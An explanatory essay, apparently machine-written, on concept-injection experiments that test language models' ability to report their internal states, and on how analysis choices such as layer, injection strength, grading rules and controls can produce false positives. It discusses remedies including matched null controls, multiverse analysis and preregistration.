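# Forking-path analysis choices in experiments on language models' self-knowledge, and whether multiverse analysis and preregistration can guard against them

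## How concept injection tests a model's self-knowledge

Concept injection tests whether a large language model can report on its own internal states. The experimenter changes numbers inside the model to represent a known concept, such as "bread", and asks the model whether it notices anything. If the answers follow the change, the model's self-reports are at least partly connected to its internal states. Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Lindsey (2026) ran on nine versions of Claude and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and first put the results online in October 2025.

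Researchers running a concept injection experiment must decide where in the model to inject the concept, how strongly to inject it, what to ask the model and which answers to count. Psychologists call such a decision a forking path if another defensible choice could have changed the result. Psychologists use two remedies. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version of a study and report them all. In a preregistration, they publicly record their decisions before they know the results. Whether either remedy suits experiments on language models depends on how those experiments work.

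### Activations, layers and steering vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In computing the logits from the text, the model produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which an experimenter with access to the model can read or change.

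The computation runs through a stack of stages, or layers. Google's Gemma3-27B, a mid-sized model that turns up often in this research, has 62. At each token position the model carries one long list of numbers, a vector, from the first layer to the last, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the outcome back in. Leaving out some technicalities, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, the rule is:

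stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying the stream by one fixed matrix gives the logits, as described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026.

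Since the layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too, and the later layers will process the addition along with everything else. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes the model's output towards some concept or manner when added this way. Researchers used such vectors to change models' behaviour before anyone used them to test self-knowledge. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that adding more of the direction yields more of the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

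### Why asking is not enough

Chatbots usually give a sensible answer when asked what they are thinking, but Lindsey explains that this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training text includes many people describing their own thoughts. A model can learn to produce similar descriptions whether or not they match anything inside it.

Even a true self-description is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right because its developers trained it to give that answer, and it would give the same answer whatever its activations were doing at the time. Barez and colleagues cite a less obvious case from Song and colleagues, who had models estimate their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token). The models estimated their own temperature no better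 than that of other models. A good guess could come from general knowledge of how chatbots write.

Concept injection lets the experimenter switch a feature of the model's internal state on and off, and so know independently whether it is present, which conversation alone does not allow.

### Making the vector and adding it

The injection itself is one line of arithmetic:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

Here *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position, *v* is the steering vector, *α* is the injection strength, and *h*′ is what the later layers receive. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and wrote the injection the same way.

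To get *v* for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. That recording also contains other information, such as that the text is a request, that it is in English, and that a reply is due. So he made the same recording for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "vinegar", and subtracted the average of those recordings. The remainder is roughly what sets bread apart from other topics.

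Suppose, for example, that the residual stream had only three numbers. If the request about bread gave (5, 1, 2) and the average over the other words was (3, 1, 3), the steering vector would be (2, 0, −1). Injecting it at strength 4 would add (8, 0, −4), four times the difference that the word makes in ordinary use. Lindsey also injected each vector at the same layer he took it from, so changing the layer changes both the place of the injection and the vector.

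It is hard to establish how far *v* represents bread. Lindsey's evidence is that injecting the vector strongly enough makes the model's responses drift towards the word, and he concedes that the vectors may carry other meanings too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some idea of how much else they may carry. The experimenters built vectors the same way for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, and split each into two parts. One part consisted of directions that dispose the model to say particular words, and held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Injecting that part alone led the model to report the concept in many trials. The other part, with about 93% of the variance, produced few reports even at several times the strength.

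### The injected-thoughts experiment, step by step

The test is a short scripted conversation. The user first claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the insides of models, and says they can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on 50% of trials. The model's reply, "Ok.", is also scripted. The user then begins Trial 1 by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought is about. The model writes its own answer.

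The injection begins at the blank line just before "Trial 1" and continues through the question and every token of the model's answer, so the model processes the explanation of the experiment without it. Because the injection is still active during the answer, it also pushes the model towards saying "bread". Once the model has written that word, it could infer from its own text that something is off. Lindsey's scoring includes a condition to deal with this.

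For the main runs, Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words, including dust, origami, sadness, dirigibles and milk. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and layers spaced roughly evenly from the bottom of the model to the top. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, with words drawn at random from the list. He set the temperature to 1, so that the same prompt could yield different answers, and sampled 100 tokens per answer.

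An answer had to meet four conditions to count as a success:

- It affirms that there is an injected thought.
- It names the injected concept correctly.
- It reports the detection before it mentions the concept.
- It is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers using two sets of written instructions, one for coherence and one for the other three conditions. An answer had to pass both. Under the coherence instructions, an answer also fails if it denies having thoughts or mental states, according to the original web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. What should count as a success is disputed.

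Some of the failures illustrate the conditions. With "amphitheaters" injected in a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied any injected thought, then called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reversed itself. That response fails the third condition. With "ocean" injected, the model wrongly denied detecting anything, although the vector had plainly affected its output, which went on to say "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

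It helps to keep two abilities apart. Detection is saying that something was injected; identification is naming the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study on open models, defines the rates as conditional probabilities:

- detection rate = P(detect | injection)
- false positive rate = P(detect | no injection)
- introspection rate = P(detect and identify | injection)

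Lindsey's success rate is of the last kind, and also includes his conditions on order and coherence. Detection is better evidence of self-knowledge than naming the concept. We should expect a model to say "bread" when someone adds a bread vector late in the computation, since steering vectors have that effect. But a correct "yes" requires some part of the computation to respond to a mismatch between the altered activations and the rest of the context, and that response has to affect the answer. Naming the right word after the "yes" therefore adds less evidence than it seems to.

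### Results and controls

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. The other seven models, all older, had lower success rates, with no clear relation to their general capability. For Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At low strengths, the model typically denied that anything had happened. At high strengths, the concept dominated its response ("fruits and vegetables are good for me"), and at even higher strengths its output became garbled. In a separate comparison of word types, Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal.

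With 50 trials per combination, a 20% success rate means around ten successes. A standard 95% interval for that result is 11% to 33%, so the estimate is rough. It is clearly above zero if the false positive rate is low, which depends on the controls.

A sham run uses the same prompt with no injection. Lindsey counted no false positives in 100 sham runs for any of the production models (the versions of Claude that Anthropic released). Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still well below 20%. Lederman and Mahowald likewise found none in 30 sham runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and none in 50 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. So the prompt alone does not lead these models to claim an injected thought.

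Not every kind of model had a false positive rate of zero. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, and some of them often claimed injected thoughts in sham runs. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, also had fairly high false positive rates, and none did better with an injection than without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the same for the base version of Gemma3-27B. That model claimed a detection in 42.3% of sham runs and about 40% of runs with an injection at moderate strengths, so without the sham runs it would have looked like a success.

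Sham runs cannot rule out that an injection makes a model more inclined to answer yes to any question, perhaps by lowering its confidence. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 control questions that were unrelated to injected thoughts and had no as the right answer. Ten were about the world ("Do snakes have eyelids?") and ten about the model itself ("Can you smell or hear things?"). The injections did not make yes answers more frequent. At high enough strengths the answers were neither yes nor no, but this did not happen at strength 2, the setting used for the layer comparison in Opus 4.1.

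That result is evidence against a general bias towards answering yes. It is weaker evidence against a narrower bias, because the control questions left out the preamble about a researcher injecting thoughts. If an injection favoured yes only after a preamble of that sort, the controls could have failed to detect it. Lederman and Mahowald later wrote controls that stay closer to the original prompt.

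Another control replaced the concept vectors with random ones, which had to be stronger before the model reported any injection. Even when Lindsey scaled them to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. So the model's detection does not depend only on the size of the disturbance. It does not require a meaningful concept either, since the model reported no injections in the sham runs. Reversing the sign of the concept vectors supports a similar conclusion. At strength 4 the reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals, though nobody knows what the opposite of "bread" would represent in a model. With both random and reversed vectors, the words the model named ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words but leaves open that the detection was genuine.

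### The four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey proposes that a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria.

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state it describes. Had the state been different, the description would have changed with it.
3. **Internality.** The influence of the state on the description does not run through the model's own written output. A model that notices it keeps bringing up bread, and concludes that bread is on its mind, has read its transcript like any outsider.
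4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model has registered something about its state, such as the presence of an odd thought, before or while it produces the report. A report that merely turns the state into words does not qualify.

The experiment meets the first two criteria fairly directly. The experimenter knows which concept was injected, so he can check the model's answer, and he can compare runs with and without the injection. For internality, Lindsey relies on the requirement that detection come before any mention of the concept.

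The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it leans towards the word "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model replies that it is thinking about love, but it may have started with a stock phrase and filled the gap with the favoured word, recognising nothing until the sentence was finished. Asking whether there is an injected thought is meant to rule out this explanation, because the lean towards "love" does not itself produce a "yes". Lindsey also tried simpler prompts such as "What are you thinking about?", but regards success on those as less impressive because they don't rule it out. He acknowledges that the question about injected thoughts provides only indirect evidence, and none of his experiments identifies a metacognitive representation inside the model.

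Lindsey also notes that the models usually fail, even at the best setting. The experiments do not establish the mechanism behind the results, which could be shallow and narrow. Only the model's detection and naming of the concept can be checked against the facts, so other details, such as Opus 4.1's description of a thought as "overly intense", may be invented. Each experiment used one or a few prompt templates, and Lindsey expects the results to depend on the choice of template, possibly a good deal. He declines to draw conclusions about consciousness.

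Models do not encounter injected vectors in training or ordinary use, so success in these experiments may not carry over to natural conditions. The unfamiliar setting may also make the test unusually hard. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as saying that the experiments are "kind of on hard mode" because they ask for something the model has never encountered in training.

### The choices behind the result

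Lindsey had to settle each of the following points before there could be a figure of 20%.

| Choice | Lindsey's setting |
|---|---|
| Source text for the vector | "Tell me about {word}." |
| Token at which to record activations | The last one before the reply |
| Baseline to subtract | Mean over 100 other words |
| Concepts to inject | 50 randomly selected words |
| Models | Nine production versions of Claude, plus helpful-only and base models |
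| Layers | Roughly even intervals through the whole model |
| Layer that supplies the vector | Same as the injection layer |
| Injection strengths | 1, 2, 4 and 8 |
| Start of the injection | The blank line before "Trial 1" |
| End of the injection | The end of the model's answer |
| Wording of the prompt | Full explanation of the set-up, a stated 50% injection rate, a scripted "Ok.", a two-part question |
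| Sampling | Temperature 1, 100 tokens |
| Trials | 50 per combination of model, layer and strength |
| Success criterion | Affirmation, correct concept, detection before mention, coherence |
| Answers that deny having mental states | Failures |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions |
| Sham runs | 100 |
| Control questions | 20, half about the world and half about the model |
| Random vectors | 100 trials, length matched to a concept vector at strength 8 |
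| Headline figure | Success rate at the best layer and strength |

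## What a forking path is and how it produces a false positive

Lindsey could have changed most of his settings without anyone objecting. He could have used a different sentence to produce the vectors, had the scripted user explain less, or had the grader accept answers that it rejected. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) called such choices forking paths, after a story by Borges. In *The garden of forking paths*, they argued that psychologists who run a single analysis in good faith can still report noise, because different data would have led them to a different analysis.

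### Why one honest analysis can mislead

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which should limit false positives to 1 in 20 studies of effects that don't exist. Because the calculation covers all the other data sets that chance could have produced, it is valid only if the researcher would have analysed every one of them in the same way.

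Gelman and Loken write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and *φ* for the choices that go into it. They separate four procedures:

- *T*(*y*): only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*): several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run another if the data had looked different.
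- *T*(*y*; *φ*best(*y*)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. This is fishing.

Psychologists accused of fishing usually reply that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken believe them, but think the data influenced the choice of test. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (*American Scientist*, 2014), the published version of their essay, they add that choosing a test this way has the same effect as deliberate fishing.

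Their clearest example is a pair of studies published in the same journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues reported that fertility affected how women voted, but they compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. If the early days of the cycle had spoiled Beall and Tracy's pattern, they could have left those days out too and cited the literature for it, and this would have felt like standard practice.

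Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that an effect for red alone, for pink alone or for both together would have confirmed it. They admit that it is somewhat paradoxical to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but reply that a p-value is already a claim about data nobody saw, so anyone who relies on one has to accept that such analyses matter. Counting the analyses a researcher ran is therefore not enough, as Gelman (2016) told the American Statistical Association in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*. One also needs to know which analyses the researcher would have run on other data.

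Lindsey reports success rates rather than relying on p-values, but the argument still applies. A 20% success rate is impressive only if a model without self-knowledge would have scored lower. The rate also depends on how the experimenter grades ambiguous answers. With "secrecy" injected, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed something that might be an injected thought, "perhaps related to concealment", and then doubted whether the thought was injected at all. Experimenters could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a success. An experimenter who chooses the grading rule after reading such answers has followed a forking path, even if they tally the successes only once. Written grading instructions prevent this only if the experimenter wrote them before reading the answers.

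Gelman and Loken also say the problem is minor when the real effect is large, the sample is big and the measurements are precise, because most of the paths then lead to the same conclusion.

### How quickly the errors add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call the same kind of flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the decisions about data collection and analysis that a researcher has to make and can usually justify either way. In about 30 psychology articles on reaction times, they found authors discarding responses as "too fast" if they were under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and none of these limits is wrong.

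To measure how much flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate, they simulated experiments with no real effect. Each experiment had two groups of 20 observations unless the scenario specified otherwise. They drew 15,000 samples for each scenario and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05. Without flexibility, the false-positive rate would be 5%.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
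|---|---|
| Test two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the result is not yet significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose outcome measures and add observations | 14.4% |
| Choose outcome measures, add observations and control for gender | 30.9% |
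| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and his co-authors also ran a real experiment. Undergraduates who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard another song (p = 0.040). This was a false positive, since a song cannot change when somebody was born. The result depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33. They had also collected ten other measures they could have used, dropped a third song, and checked the results after about every ten participants without deciding beforehand when to stop. Their first write-up mentioned none of these last three things, but it met the reporting standards of the time.

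False-positive rates rise steeply because each choice multiplies the number of possible versions of an experiment. An injection experiment with seven layers and five strengths to choose from has 35 versions. Adding two prompt wordings and two success criteria brings the total to 140.

### Fishing, multiple testing and tuning

A researcher can follow a forking path without bad intent and while running only one analysis, whereas fishing is deliberate. This is partly why Gelman prefers the newer term "forking paths", which he calls "less of an accusation and more of a description" in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*.

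In ordinary multiple testing, the researcher runs a known number of tests and reports that number, so readers can correct for it. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A sweep over layers and strengths is ordinary multiple testing, since the experimenter runs every combination and anyone can count them.

Nobody can count the analyses that a researcher would have run on other data. A post on Gelman's blog, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, calls this problem "multiple potential testing". Simmons and his co-authors rejected corrected significance thresholds as a general cure because it is unclear how many degrees of freedom contributed to a given finding. In most injection studies, we can count the comparisons in the grid, but not the prompt drafts the experimenter might have tried or the answers they might have reclassified.

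Choosing the best layer also resembles hyperparameter tuning, in which a developer tries out settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, and keeps whichever works best. Tuning is harmless when the developer then measures performance on test data that played no part in the choice. Some researchers defend the search for the best injection setting on similar grounds, but an experimenter who reports the score from the same trials used to pick the setting has skipped that step. Even fresh trials would confirm only that the model gives those answers at that setting. They would not show whether the answers come from self-knowledge, a question that does not arise in hyperparameter tuning.

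### Selection on noise

Suppose a model has no self-knowledge, and that on any trial it has a 2% chance of producing an answer that happens to count as a success. The experimenter runs 50 trials in each cell of the grid, so the average cell has one success. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution:

P(4 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] = 1 − [0.364 + 0.372 + 0.186 + 0.061] ≈ 0.018

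Four or more successes, an apparent rate of at least 8%, occur in only 1.8% of cells. With 35 independent cells, the chance that at least one reaches that rate is 1 − (1 − 0.018)³⁵, or about 47%. With 140 it is 92%, so an experimenter who reports only the best of 140 cells will very probably report a success rate at least four times the true one.

| Successes in 50 trials | One cell | Best of 35 | Best of 140 |
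|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.8% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 47% | 92% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 11% | 36% |
| 10 or more | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Real cells are correlated, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and two success criteria applied to the same answers will mostly agree. If the two criteria always agreed, the 140 cells would amount to 70, and the 92% would fall to 71%. If all the cells always had the same count, searching would make no difference and the figure would return to 1.8%. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a lower correlation between two outcome measures likewise produced more false positives. Their three tests on correlated measures gave a false-positive rate of 9.5%, whereas three independent tests would have given 14.3%.

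However the cells are correlated, the chance that the best one reaches a given number of successes is at most the single-cell probability multiplied by the number of cells. Lindsey's 20% is about ten successes in 50. The chance that the best of 140 cells reaches ten is at most about 1 in 140,000, and for a thousand cells it is at most 1 in 20,000. A Bonferroni correction at the usual 5% level would require six successes for 35 cells and seven for 140, both fewer than ten.

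The 2% false-positive rate is an assumption, but the conclusion also holds at 3%, about the highest rate consistent with Lindsey's sham runs. At 3%, the chance that the best of 140 independent cells would reach ten successes is about 1 in 3,500. At 8%, the search would find a cell with ten successes more than half the time, but a model with that rate would get through 100 sham runs without a false positive only about once in 4,000 attempts. Trials that played no part in the search also provide some evidence. Lindsey fixed the best layer and a strength of 2 and tried five categories of words, from famous people to verbs, and Opus 4.1 had successes in all five.

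So chance alone does not explain the 20%. More trials would settle any remaining doubt about chance. Going from 50 to 500 per cell cuts the standard deviation of a 2% rate from 2.0 to 0.6 percentage points, so chance would inflate the best cell's rate much less.

All of this takes the rate of false successes from sham runs. If the injection itself raises that rate, the calculation no longer applies.

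### Selection on a confound

An injection has side effects, such as a bias towards answering yes, that vary with the layer and the strength. A side effect is a confound if it produces the same answers that self-knowledge would. An experimenter who searches the grid of layers and strengths for the most detections will tend to find the cell where the confound is strongest. Because the confound's effect is real, it will show up again on fresh trials, and running ten times as many trials will only measure it more precisely.

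*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction for research on models' internals in general. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Such a correction removes that kind of error, but it does not help when the quantity measured differs from the one the claim is about. For many such cases, the paper recommends applying the same analysis to a system known to lack the ability in question and comparing the results.

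Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) give a worked example of a confound in an injection grid in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at eight layers and five injection strengths, for a total of 40 cells. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and recorded the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, which strongly favored "NO", so they scored each answer by how far the difference moved from that baseline.

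In most cells accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but at the first layer and the highest strength it was 97.3%, which luck could not plausibly explain. The experimenters then repeated the injections while asking control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In the best cell, the injection moved the answer about detection towards yes by 3.19 logits and the answers to the control questions by 3.22. Across all 40 cells the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.01. The injection pushed the model towards yes in the early layers and slightly towards no in the later ones, whatever the question was.

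The 97.3% also depended on the scoring. Adding 3.19 to −3.96 gives −0.77, so the model still favoured "NO" on average, even in the best cell.

This result does not directly apply to Claude, because Lindsey found no extra yes answers to his control questions. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether larger models have an ability that the small one lacks. They show that a search can find a very high detection rate that is entirely a side effect, and that neither a larger sample nor a correction for multiple testing would have revealed the problem.

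### The matched null

A little algebra shows what kind of control is needed. Let *S*(*c*) be the true success rate in cell *c*, and *Ŝ*(*c*) the rate observed in a limited number of trials. Suppose the model has no self-knowledge, so that a suitable control has the same true rate in every cell. The experimenter reports the best injection cell and compares it with the control in some single cell *c*₀. On average the gap between them will be:

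E[max *Ŝ*(*c*)] − *S*(*c*₀) = (E[max *Ŝ*(*c*)] − max *S*(*c*)) + (max *S*(*c*) − *S*(*c*₀))

The first bracket is the effect of selection on noise, which shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows. The second is the effect of selection on a confound, which does not depend on the number of trials. Neither bracket is ever negative, so the experimenter should expect a gap in favour of self-knowledge even though the model has none.

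The remedy is to search the control in the same way. If the experimenter runs the control in the same cells, with the same number of trials and success criterion, and reports its best cell too, the expected gap is zero when there is no self-knowledge. This control is a matched null. For the small Llama model, the experimenter would have compared 3.19 logits with 3.22 from the matched null. The 3.19 would have looked like strong evidence if the experimenter had compared it with control answers from one of the late layers, where the average shift was about −0.4.

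Sham runs cannot show how often injection itself causes false positives. At strength zero the injection formula reduces to *h*′ = *h* at every layer, so all cells of a sham grid test the same condition. An experimenter could split 1,750 sham runs into 35 groups of 50 and report the best group, which would reproduce the luck of the search but not any side effect of injection. Lederman and Mahowald kept the explanation about injected thoughts but ended by asking whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes in up to 12–16% of trials at one layer and less often at later layers. They still regard the detections in their main experiment as genuine, but this result shows that a false-positive rate of zero in sham runs does not guarantee a rate near zero under injection.

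Lindsey comes closer to a matched null in another of his experiments. He inserted a random word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The reply was usually an apology, but less often if he had injected the matching concept beforehand. He reports the largest reduction in apologies over all layers and strengths. His baseline includes trials in which he injected an unrelated concept, which controls for side effects that any injection would have. But the largest of many differences will still tend to be above zero by chance, so a fully matched null would also need the largest difference that a second unrelated concept can produce across the same layers and strengths.

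For the question about injected thoughts, the right control depends on the claim. Random vectors are a fair control for the claim that a model detects concepts in particular, but a poor one for the claim that it detects disturbances, because a random vector is a disturbance and a model that reports it is right. A random vector also has no correct name, so Lindsey's 9 detections in 100 trials with random vectors are not directly comparable with a 20% rate that includes naming the concept.

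Control questions can test for a bias towards yes, but only if they are about as easy to sway as the real question. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that, under injection, the probability of a yes to questions about introspection rose by up to 39.1 percentage points. It moved by less than 0.2 points for questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points for questions the model often gets wrong. In several conditions, those questions moved more than the introspection questions did. The effect therefore looks overwhelming when compared with the obvious questions, but the largest introspection shift is only about 1.5 times the largest shift for questions the model often gets wrong.

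An experimenter could avoid the search by reporting the average over the grid, but that can hide a real ability. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked models which of ten sentences had received an injection, a task where a bias towards answering yes doesn't help. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was right 100% of the time at its best setting but 14.4% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

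A matched null compares the best setting in the experiment with the best setting of a control. Twenty controls are enough for a conventional test. If the best injection cell beats the best cell of every control, the counting rule that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives for such tests yields p = 1/21, just under 0.05. Lindsey already had 20 control questions, but most have settled answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Changing an answer the model is sure of takes a much stronger injection than changing its answer to a question about its own thoughts.

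## The choice of layer and injection strength

No theory gives the right layer or strength for an injection, so experimenters either search a grid or pick values that seem reasonable. A poor choice can produce a false positive or hide a real ability. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, detection ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer alone.

### Earlier or later, weaker or stronger

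The layer determines how much of the model's computation can act on the injected vector. After an early injection, nearly all the attention and MLP steps are still to come, and they may amplify the vector, spread it to other tokens or weaken it. After a very late injection, little remains except the conversion of the residual stream into logits, so the main effect is to make related words more likely.

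The choice of layer also limits how much an injection can affect later tokens. If the experimenter injects a vector into one sentence and the model answers later, attention in some layer above the injection has to carry the effect forward. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested this in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When they blocked all attention from later tokens to the injected sentence, the injection had no effect on those tokens. Such an experiment should therefore work best with an injection in an early layer, because more layers remain above it to carry the effect forward. Lindsey kept injecting the vector while the model answered, so his experiment relied less on attention to earlier tokens. This may be why his success rate peaked two thirds of the way through the model.

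Injection strength has a useful range. If the injection is too weak, the later layers absorb it and the model still answers "no". If it is too strong, the output becomes garbled and the rate of coherent detections falls, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports. A grid of widely spaced strengths can miss this range.

A null result at a few layers and strengths is weak evidence that a model can't introspect. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no detection in a model where Lederman and Mahowald did find it. The post presents this as refuting the idea that all large chatbots can introspect, and suggests that Anthropic's training may give Claude the ability. That may be right, but a difference in layer or strength could also explain the disagreement.

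### Why strengths in different papers are not comparable

The injection strength multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on that vector's length. Lindsey multiplied the raw difference between two sets of activations, while Hahami et al. first scaled every vector to length 1. A strength of 4 therefore means four times the raw difference in Lindsey's experiments and a vector of length 4 in Hahami et al.'s.

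The size of the activations matters too. Rubin and colleagues set the strength as a multiple of their typical length, which amounts to reporting:

relative strength = (*α* × length of *v*) / (typical length of *h*)

They also converted the injection strength from an earlier experiment to this scale. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and his co-authors used a strength of 5 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations there have a median length of 2.464, so the relative strength was 5/2.464, or about 2, meaning the injected vector was about twice as long as the median activation.

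Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the stream's norm usually grows with depth, so an injection of fixed strength disturbs an early layer more than a late one. Hahami et al. found their 97.3% detection rate at the first layer and their highest strength, which was probably the largest disturbance of any setting they tested.

Differences between models can be much larger. *Open Character Training*, a study of how to give chatbots a persona, used strengths of 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 525 for Gemma 3 4B to get similar responses.

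Scaling injection strength to the activations removes only part of the problem. Rubin and colleagues tested whether the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could identify which of nine sentences contained an injection. At a relative strength of 4, it succeeded in 89.6% of trials when the injection was at layer 0 but in 37.7% at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Rubin and colleagues warn that vectors of equal relative length may not disrupt the computation equally.

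### How long the injection lasts

An experimenter also chooses how many tokens receive the injected vector. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) injects it at a single token, so the model has to carry information about the injection forward to report it. DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, detected 1.2% of these injections before training. After training on such examples, it reached 85% on new concepts at a strength of 40.

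A longer injection gives the model more to detect, but if it continues during the answer, it also makes the model more likely to name the concept. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the blog experiment by vgel that grew into *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by injecting the vector only during the first turn of the conversation and removing it before asking the question. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stores some results of its computation for each token and reuses them when processing later tokens. After the vector was removed, the only traces of the injection were in those stored results.

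| Study | Model | Strength | Tokens injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude | 1 to 8 | From just before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer |
| vgel | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20, at each of 22 layers | The first turn only |
| *Training Introspective Behavior* | DeepSeek-7B | 40 | One token |
| Rubin and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B | 0.25 to 4 times the typical activation | One sentence out of nine |

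vgel's numbers also suggest that the length of the injected text matters. With a short explanation of the experiment, injecting "cat" barely changed the probability of a yes. Adding a document arguing that language models can introspect raised it to 53%. The document also gave vgel many more tokens to inject, so vgel tried meaningless filler of the same length. The probability reached only 4%, and vgel concluded that length was not the whole explanation.

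Probabilities near zero hide large changes, however. The difference between the yes and no logits is the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), so vgel's figures convert as follows:

| Injected text | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with "cat" | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| With the document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| With filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |
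| With the document, but a false statement of where the injection is | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |

The filler shifted the logits toward yes as much as the document did. It produced fewer yes answers because the model favored no more strongly to begin with. But length cannot fully explain the shift, because the false statement more than halved it while barely changing the length. These results come from one vector in one model.

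Researchers later disagreed about the duration of the injection. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models with the vector still active while the model answered. The post argues that an active vector can make the model name the right concept without any self-knowledge. In the comments, one of the *Latent Introspection* researchers replied that this objection does not apply to their design, because they switch the vector off before the model answers. In their paper, Qwen had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list. With the most favourable prompt, it chose "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never chose "cats" or "bread", the two concepts in the original blog post.

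Once the vector is turned off, it can no longer push the model directly towards a word. But *Latent Introspection* acknowledges that the injected concept may persist in the stored results. The model might then answer as if the earlier turn had been about death, without detecting the interference.

### Two versions of one paper

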